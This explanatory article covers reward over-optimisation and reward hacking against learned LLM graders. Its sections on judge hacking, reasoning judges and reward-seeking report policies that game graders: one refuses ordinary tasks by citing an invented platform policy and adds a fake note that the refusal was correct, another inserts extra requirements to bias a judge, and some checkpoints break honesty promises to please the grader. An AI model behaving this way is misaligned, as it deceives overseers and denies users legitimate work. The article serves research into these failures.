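# Reward over-optimisation in learned graders of code and research outputs

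## What a learned grader is and how it becomes a training reward

Reward over-optimisation is a failure in machine learning in which a model's training score keeps rising after the quality of its work has stopped improving or begun to fall. It can happen because reinforcement learning trains the model to increase a proxy reward, a number that only approximates the quality the developers want. For language models, this number increasingly comes from another language model, called a learned grader. Developers use learned graders to score code, research plans, experiment records and whole studies, and training shifts the model under development (the policy) towards whatever scores well.

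In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) ran a small version of this. The policy, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, gets a programming problem and writes a Python function. A grader model about ten times larger then receives the problem, a reference solution and the function, and outputs one character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without the code being run. The training algorithm uses that character as the reward and adjusts the policy's weights to make functions like those marked 1 more likely. The grader's entire prompt, printed in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), is about sixty words long and forbids any reasoning before the verdict.

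### From written verdict to number

That grader is a language model that writes its judgement as text. It is called a generative grader, or often an "LLM judge". Its input always includes the task and the output under review. Many developers add a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria that the grader marks one by one. With a rubric, the score is then a weighted sum of the marks, as in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

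The simplest way to get a score from a learned grader is to ask it for a number. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service the company is retiring, describes a reply with one field for a list of reasoning steps and another for a numeric result. The software clips the result to the permitted range and turns anything non-numeric into 0.

Another method takes the number from the model's probabilities. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, divide the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. Two outputs that would both get a printed "Yes" can therefore score 0.55 and 0.99. The prompt in *Reinforcement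 Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the grader to act as a computer science teacher marking a student's Python. The reward again comes from the Yes and No scores, and nobody runs the program.

A learned grader can be much more accurate if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In a showcase example from Zhang and colleagues, a word problem asks for the price of two streaming services that cost $10 each, less 20% for buying both. The solution being graded overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A conventional grader, which outputs only a score, gave this solution 0.999. A generative grader worked through the steps in writing several times, and its average score was 0.0015.

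A programmatic verifier does the same job by fixed rules. It may be a test suite, a parser that checks whether code is grammatical, a script that compares an answer with a stored one, or a proof checker. A confident comment above a broken function has no effect on a parser. But the rules can still be wrong. In Fetanat's evaluation, 257 of the 421 problems came from MBPP, a standard set of short Python exercises, and the prompts did not give the function name that the tests call, so working functions with other names failed. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the share of MBPP problems that the untrained model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

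### Why laboratories use learned graders

The main reasons to use a learned grader for code are the time and resources that testing takes. Running a program that a model has just written requires tests and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no harm. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeScaler* that good tests are scarce and come mainly from programming contests. Their verified collection has 24,000 problems. Synthetic collections have more than 400,000 but lack known-correct solutions to check the tests against, and a policy trained on nearly twice as much synthetic data still performed worse than one trained on verified data. Their learned grader, which outputs only a score, picks among candidate programs with a tenth of the delay of unit tests.

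Tests from real software projects have other faults. Shum and colleagues note that they are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the bug. A pass-or-fail result also cannot rank two failed attempts. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls execution-based rewards "slow, sparse, and misleading", though its remedy was often another program. A static check, which inspects code without running it, cut training time by up to half for some models. So slow execution is a reason to grade code without running it, but only sometimes a reason to use a learned grader.

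The case for learned graders is stronger outside code, because a research plan has no test suite. An experiment may take days of computing to produce a result, and a training run needs thousands of scores. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that rule-based checks depend on well-structured reference answers, which most subjects lack. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using rules and tests to score tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative grader with rubrics to score the rest. DeepSeek trains one network as both the policy and the grader, which saves a lot of human annotation. It also risks a problem described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), in which policies and graders that develop together end up with the same blind spots.

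### One training step with eight outputs

Most of the experiments above use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). For each task, the policy writes a group of outputs, and the method compares their scores with one another. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, and Fetanat sampled eight.

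Suppose the grader returns 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The mean is 0.75 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.43. Each output then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group spread

The six accepted outputs each get an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43, or about +0.58, and the two rejected ones each get −1.73. Every token in an output has that output's advantage. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any one token's probability.

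The arithmetic is the same whether or not the verdicts are right. If one of the six accepted functions does not even parse, it gets +0.58 like the others. Mistakes can earn more on hard tasks. If all eight outputs are wrong and the grader mistakenly accepts one, the mean is 0.125, the spread is 0.33, and the accepted output earns +2.65, the largest advantage any output in a group of eight can get. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the spread gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

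If all eight outputs score 1, the mean is 1 and every difference from it is 0, so every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant added to the spread prevents division by zero.) The same happens if all eight score 0 or all eight score 0.7. Such a group gives the policy no signal about which outputs are better. Lenient graders produce many of these groups. Fetanat's large judge accepted 84% of the untrained model's individual answers on the evaluation problems, and at that rate at least a quarter of all groups of eight would score all 1s. Finer scores break the ties, but because the formula divides by the spread, differences of 0.01 between outputs produce advantages as large as differences of 1, even if the 0.01 is noise.

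### Best-of-n, and how to measure a grader

Best-of-n selection optimises against a grader without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes n outputs for a task, the grader scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used this method to raise the score of Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, from 73% to 93.4% on grade-school mathematics. Shum and colleagues used it to raise a coding agent's score from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. However, a larger n also makes it more likely that the grader will overrate at least one output. When Shum and colleagues trained graders on fewer than 5,000 examples, the selected solutions sometimes got worse as n grew, because a single overrated solution could be selected over better ones.

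A grader that is good at picking the best of several outputs can still be a poor training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two graders with almost identical best-of-n gains, 4.7% and 4.5%. As a training reward, one produced smooth improvement and the other led to collapse. Best-of-n depends only on which output the grader ranks first, while GRPO uses the score of every output in the group, including the many near misses. The grader that failed in training had an AUC 0.095 lower, and its scores predicted the actual probability of success much less accurately. AUC is the chance that a grader scores a random correct output above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

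The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts. Fetanat measured a nearly pure case by adding one extra bracket to working Python, an error that stops the code from running and that a parser always catches. The judge accepted 84.1% of the answers before the change and 60.2% after it. Counting ties as half, those rates give an AUC of about 0.62 for telling an intact answer from a broken one.

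The harm from a false-positive rate depends on how many wrong outputs reach the grader. Only 0.4% of the untrained model's answers failed to parse, so they made up 0.23% of the judge's approvals, even though it accepted nearly half of them. Fetanat later generated new answers from two saved copies of trained models, and well over half of the code was malformed. For the copy trained on the judge's verdicts, 59% of the judge's approvals went to code that could not run. This share rose mostly because the model wrote far more broken code, as the judge's acceptance rate for such code rose only from 48% to 61%.

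### The KL penalty

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. A KL penalty adds a multiple of that distance to the quantity that training minimises. GRPO calculates the penalty for each token as β(u − log u − 1), where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, as does Fetanat. At that setting, the penalty is about 0.008 for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model, and 0.056 for one that has become ten times as likely. These penalties are small compared with an advantage of 0.58, but they apply to every token of every output and always pull the policy towards the reference.

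The penalty is there because a grader is usually most reliable on outputs like those its developers tested it on, which tend to resemble the starting model's. But it penalises movement towards better code as much as movement towards errors the grader misses. Details vary between methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO, an older algorithm, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, which may also discourage long answers. In one variant of GRPO, Shao and colleagues replace the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, so the policy can move far from the original model through small steps that the penalty allows.

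### What "good" means for each output

A score can only be wrong relative to a standard. For code, that standard is fairly clear, although *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) lists programs that compile but fail their tests, and others that meet every functional requirement but expose a security flaw. The standard for research outputs needs more explanation.

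| Output | What makes it good | What a direct check would take |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does what the specification asks on every valid input; secure, efficient and readable | Running it on thorough tests, plus review |
| Research plan | Asks a question worth answering, with a method that could answer it on the available budget | Carrying out the plan, or expert judgement |
| Experiment log | Shows that the agent ran the experiment it reports, and that the results came from those runs | Rerunning the commands and comparing results |
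| Data pipeline | Delivers the right records, correctly transformed, on new data as well as old | Comparison with output known to be correct |
| Finished study | Reaches true and new conclusions that follow from its evidence | Replication |

An experiment log is one part of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions, commands, logs and results on a task. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collect, clean and reshape data before analysis. It can drop a tenth of the rows without producing an error message.

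### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task. For example, a function might store the expected answers to the visible tests and return them, or a report might include an instruction for the grader to award full marks. Someone who understands the task can often spot a hack from a single output.

Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where true quality stops rising with it. It happens over a whole course of training or selection, so a single output is not enough to identify it. Detecting it requires comparing the proxy reward with the score from a reference grader as optimisation proceeds. The reference grader is a stronger or more direct measure of quality that is kept out of training.

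Many papers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" loosely. Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, and they cite a formal definition under which hacking occurs only when raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. That definition leaves little difference between the two, but in practice either can occur without the other. A policy may cheat on three tasks in a hundred while its average work still improves, which is hacking without over-optimisation. Over-optimisation may occur without hacking if a grader slightly overrates plans that sound thorough. Over thousands of updates, the policy's plans may then grow a little longer and a little less workable, though nobody would call any single plan a cheat.

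OpenAI's guide suggests looking for policies that score highly with the model grader and poorly with human experts. That gap shows that the grader is wrong about those outputs, but not how they came about. For example, Fetanat's judge approved malformed code, but the policy may not have learned to write it to fool the judge. The copy trained on execution tests produced broken code almost as often (63% of answers, against 67% for the copy trained with the judge), and when Fetanat first sampled the two trained models, over 99% of their answers parsed. Fetanat leaves the cause open, and damage to the saved files or a fault in loading them would explain the broken brackets at least as well as anything the policy learned.

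## How optimisation exploits a grader's errors

### Quality, bias and noise

Some of a grader's mistakes do far more damage in training than others. To see which, write the score it gives an output as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

A grader's error consists of bias, which recurs across outputs of the same kind, and noise, which varies from one output to the next without any pattern a policy could learn. For example, a grader is biased if it consistently adds a few tenths of a point for a confident tone.

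Suppose a policy writes eight research plans of equal quality for one task, and four of them end with a paragraph on limitations. The grader always adds 0.2 for such a paragraph, and its scores also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within this one group, the bonus is hard to detect, because noise alone would typically shift the difference between the two sets' average scores by about 0.35. Over 1,000 such groups, the noise in the average difference shrinks to about 0.011, while the bonus is still 0.2. Reinforcement learning adds up thousands of small updates, which has much the same averaging effect, so the policy learns to end its plans with a paragraph on limitations.

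Real quality also remains after the averaging, so training pushes quality and bias up together, and the mix depends on which the policy can raise more easily. A policy that still makes simple mistakes can gain a lot of reward by fixing them. Once it has fixed the ones it can, longer or more confident answers may be the only easy way left to raise its reward. If the extra length makes the answers worse, quality starts to fall.

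A grader's bias is harmless if it adds the same constant to every score, because outputs are still ranked by their true quality, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. GRPO also removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean. Bias does harm when it differs between outputs competing on the same task. In a production case that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

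Noise matters more in best-of-n selection, where the grader reads each output once and the highest reading wins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the effect for a simple case in which quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

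If quality and noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is, in expectation, 1 point better than average. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the output is half a point better. This kind of noise makes high scores overstate quality, but expected quality still rises with the score, however hard the selection. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which this noise alone cannot cause, so they concluded that their graders had either a different kind of noise or another kind of error.

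### A policy with three kinds of answer

An invented example shows how a fall can happen without noise. At the start, 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and the grader accepts 80% of them. Another 65% are plainly wrong, and the grader accepts 15% of them. The last 5% are wrong but persuasive, and the grader accepts them all.

Optimisation multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(k × its acceptance rate), where k is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/k would produce the same distribution if it ran to completion.

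| k | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Mean acceptance | Grader's AUC on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 65% | 5% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.40 |

At first the optimiser mostly removes plainly wrong answers, and correct ones replace most of them. The share of correct answers grows as long as their acceptance rate, 80%, is above the policy's average, which passes 80% at k ≈ 4.4. After that, the only way to raise acceptance much further is to replace correct answers with persuasive wrong answers.

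The grader is the same at every k, but its AUC drops from 0.79 to 0.40 because AUC depends on which wrong answers are compared with the right ones. In this example, the share of correct answers peaks exactly when the AUC reaches 0.5. A developer who measured the AUC only once, before training, would have found 0.79 and missed the drop.

Making the persuasive answers rarer only delays the point at which they overtake the correct ones. This happens at k ≈ 9 in the example, and would happen at about k = 20 if they had started at 0.5%. Lowering their acceptance rate below that of correct answers removes the problem. If the grader accepted 75% of them, the correct share would climb towards 100% as k grew. The average false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to which answers will dominate. A grader can accept many wrong answers and still be safe to optimise against, provided that it accepts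 correct answers at a higher rate than any kind of wrong answer the policy can produce.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in real language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a grader with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each small grader. All of the graders output only a score.

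They plotted quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results, with quality measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, the researchers computed the KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. If quality peaked at n = 8, it would return to its starting level at about n = 335 under this formula.

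Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is rougher, and it cannot be right near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the small graders' own scores under either method.

β fell as graders got larger, smoothly enough to predict how high quality would peak. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started at a higher quality, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and quality was nearly the same. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the same curve of quality against KL divergence.

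Later work has kept the general shape of the curve but questioned the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate grader, and found that a plain parabola in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train the graders but found no explicit law for its effect.

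Gao and colleagues attributed β mostly to the policy moving away from the kind of text the grader was trained on. They did not expect their models to be able to actively manipulate a grader, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

The graders of 2022 were trained on tens of thousands of labelled comparisons. Many developers now instead ask an existing language model whether an answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies against such judges, and the results look different from the 2022 curves.

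The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school word problems from GSM8K under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang gave each judge the problem and the proposed solution, without a reference answer, and computed the reward from the judge's relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and ran 12 pairings of policy and judge with two to four repeats of each.

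To measure how deeply a policy fooled its judge, Wang set a threshold before training at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers that scored above it. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, this false-positive rate rose from 26.5% to 86%. The depth for that pairing is about 0.8, because the rate rose about four-fifths of the way from its starting value to 100%. The table lists the pairings by the judge's AUC before training.

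| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Judge's acceptance, step 0 → 150 | Held-out accuracy, step 0 → 150 | Depth, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.816 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.673 |
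| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.834 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not logged | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.802 |
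| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.965 |

The judges' acceptance rate rose in every pairing where Wang logged it. Held-out accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 on average at any checkpoint, and it fell substantially under the weaker judges. The policy trained against the 1B OLMo judge ended with 2% accuracy and a 100% acceptance rate.

Most of the wrong answers that got past the grader contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but gives their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge scores this answer 0.82.

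To check whether this short recipe could teach such small models anything, Wang reran it with the true label as the reward and tested on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges. Its steep falls in accuracy under weak judges still need explaining, though, because its accuracy changed little when the true label was the reward.

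In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers that the policies sampled during training became more accurate for a while. Policies sample with some randomness in training, and in the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the gain came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently. With the 3B Qwen judge, for instance, the 0.5B policy's random samples were 13 points more accurate on held-out problems after 50 steps, but its greedy answers, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, were only 0.4 points more accurate. A study that measured only the random samples might have reported an early improvement.

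Wang notes that this result differs from the 2022 curve, in which quality first rises and then falls. Before training, the 7B Qwen judge already passed 16% to 22% of wrong answers at Wang's threshold, and the rate was 43% to 56% in the five pairings with the lowest AUCs. Training moved the policies directly towards these wrongly passed answers. Wahi cites a mathematical analysis of best-of-n selection in which immediate decline is one of several possible patterns. A developer who waits for a peak in quality as a warning sign may therefore never see one.

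### Judge capability or the gap between judge and policy

Wang found that judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be fooled less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply, but size alone was a poor guide across families. With the 0.5B policy, the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

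The rival view is that judge hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang takes this view from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and colleagues, and quotes its statement that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". This is plausible because a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes, and a judge that could not have solved the problem itself is unlikely to spot them. Kenton and colleagues also found that weakening the judge made hacking faster, but this fits both views, because a weaker judge is less accurate and also less capable relative to the policy.

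To separate the effect of a judge's lead over the policy from that of its accuracy, Wang compared pairings in which the judge with the larger lead was the less accurate one. The 3B Qwen judge has a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy, in both parameters and measured skill. If the lead were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But the 0.5B policy fooled it to a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps to fool the 7B judge to that depth. The 0.5 threshold favours the 7B judge, whose depth levels off just below it. At a threshold of 0.3, the 3B judge still took fewer steps to fool, 17 compared with 45. A second comparison gave a consistent result.

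This is decent evidence against the gap view in cases where the judge is at least as strong as the policy, but twelve pairings, with only two policies, are too few to settle the question. Depth correlates at −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, and the interval for the difference between those correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so within each policy the judges rank in the same order on both measures.

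Wang barely tested a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the important case for the gap view. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solves 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%, so it is hardly weaker at the task. It also comes from a different model family and uses a different prompt format. The policy fooled it almost completely, but the same policy had also fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge almost completely, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

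Other evidence is mixed. Wang cites a creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, in which the grader's size mattered most even when the grader was far larger than the policy. Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size is consistent with this, although they tried only two sizes. Wang also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that more accurate mathematics graders could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning, which is evidence against relying on AUC alone.

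The disagreement affects how long a judge can stay in use. If its reliability depends on the gap between judge and policy, a judge that works today will fail as the policies it grades improve. It may last through several generations of policy if only its own accuracy matters. All of Wang's policies had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiment does not show which outcome a laboratory training a frontier model should expect.

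### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges answered in one word. A judge that reasons first is usually more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Meta tested whether it is also a safer reward. The result was surprising, and not a simple yes or no.

Liu and colleagues borrowed the design of the 2022 experiments. Their reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges learned to output the score directly, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning and then had a round of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for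 up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained against judges without reasoning ended with the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b followed the familiar pattern of rising and then dropping. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the drop and raised the peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the drop.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This looked like a success from the scores alone, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they read the outputs.

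One model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B against a 4B reasoning judge, had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it refused and wrote that platform policy forbade writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

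The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b, although the policy never trained against that model, and it kept working after Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading prompt to target the pattern. It also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where the judge compares two answers side by side. In creative writing the policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%.

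A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. This policy restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's, which biased it towards the policy's answer. The policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the transfer is not automatic.

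The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers would not have predicted these results. An 8B reasoning judge and a 14B judge without reasoning, which was given a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each task, agreed with the reference grader almost equally well (89.3 and 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for policies trained against the 14B judge and rose for those trained against the 8B judge. Access to the reference grader's reasoning seems to have made the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation stage, the rise and fall came back. The length of the reasoning also mattered. A judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning allowed more hacking than one that averaged 200, and policies trained against judges averaging about 980 got the highest reference scores.

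A judge that copies the reference grader's reasoning likely also copies its blind spots. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards errors the two share, which comparing their scores does not reveal. The study is usually evidence for reasoning judges if gpt-oss-120b's score defines quality, but the answers themselves are evidence against them. It also counts against the simplest form of the gap view, because an 8B policy fooled two much stronger models.

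### Particular exploits or a general aim to please the grader

The mechanisms described so far don't require a policy to represent the grader. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, so a refusal followed by a fake policy can spread in the same way as a correct sum. But a policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Repairs to the grader could be less effective against this strategy, because fixing one flaw would remove the reward for a particular exploit, but the policy could then search for another flaw.

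*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this general habit reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

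The researchers change what a model believes about the grader and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set states that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other states the reverse. Both copies then face the same test, in which the model can either keep an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete the task. The researchers avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

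They applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already behaved as if completion was rewarded, since its rate before it received any documents was close to 87%. The documents about completion therefore changed little, and the large effect came from the documents about honesty.

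Harmless coding-style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes, showed a similar trend. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later checkpoints absorb documents better.

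The study also suggests that learning particular exploits strengthens a model's general tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

One proposed reason that training produces a general habit of working out what the grader checks, even though a specific trick is easier to learn, is the variety of tasks. If 10,000 updates are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own grading flaw, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced by about 10 updates, while the general habit could be reinforced by all 10,000. The blog post *Physics of RL* builds a toy model on this idea. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training if the tasks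 are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. If the toy model is right, adding more kinds of task and grader has the drawback that it reinforces the general habit more, even though it reinforces any single exploit less.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more broadly why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures behind these changes, and the team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The team aims to give researchers common measurements for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

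Højmark and colleagues also point to signs of reward-seeking in other developers' models. For example, early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its output to match. But when the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' own experiment on Olmo 3 for a training-course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Both results could be right, because Olmo 3 and o3 may differ a good deal in the amount and variety of their reinforcement learning.

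## Graders that judge code without running it

A parser can tell for certain from the text alone whether Python code parses, but whether the code does what the task asks depends on what it does with every input it might receive. A learned grader that doesn't run the code has to trace its steps in writing for a few inputs or guess from how it looks. Working code usually has sensible variable names and a comment naming the right algorithm, so guessing works fairly well on ordinary submissions. But a policy can learn to produce such names and comments without getting the code right.

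Tracing can work very well. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor. The model traced the call gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and pointed out that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never finish. One failing input like this is enough to reject a program, but to accept one, the grader has to be right about inputs it hasn't tried.

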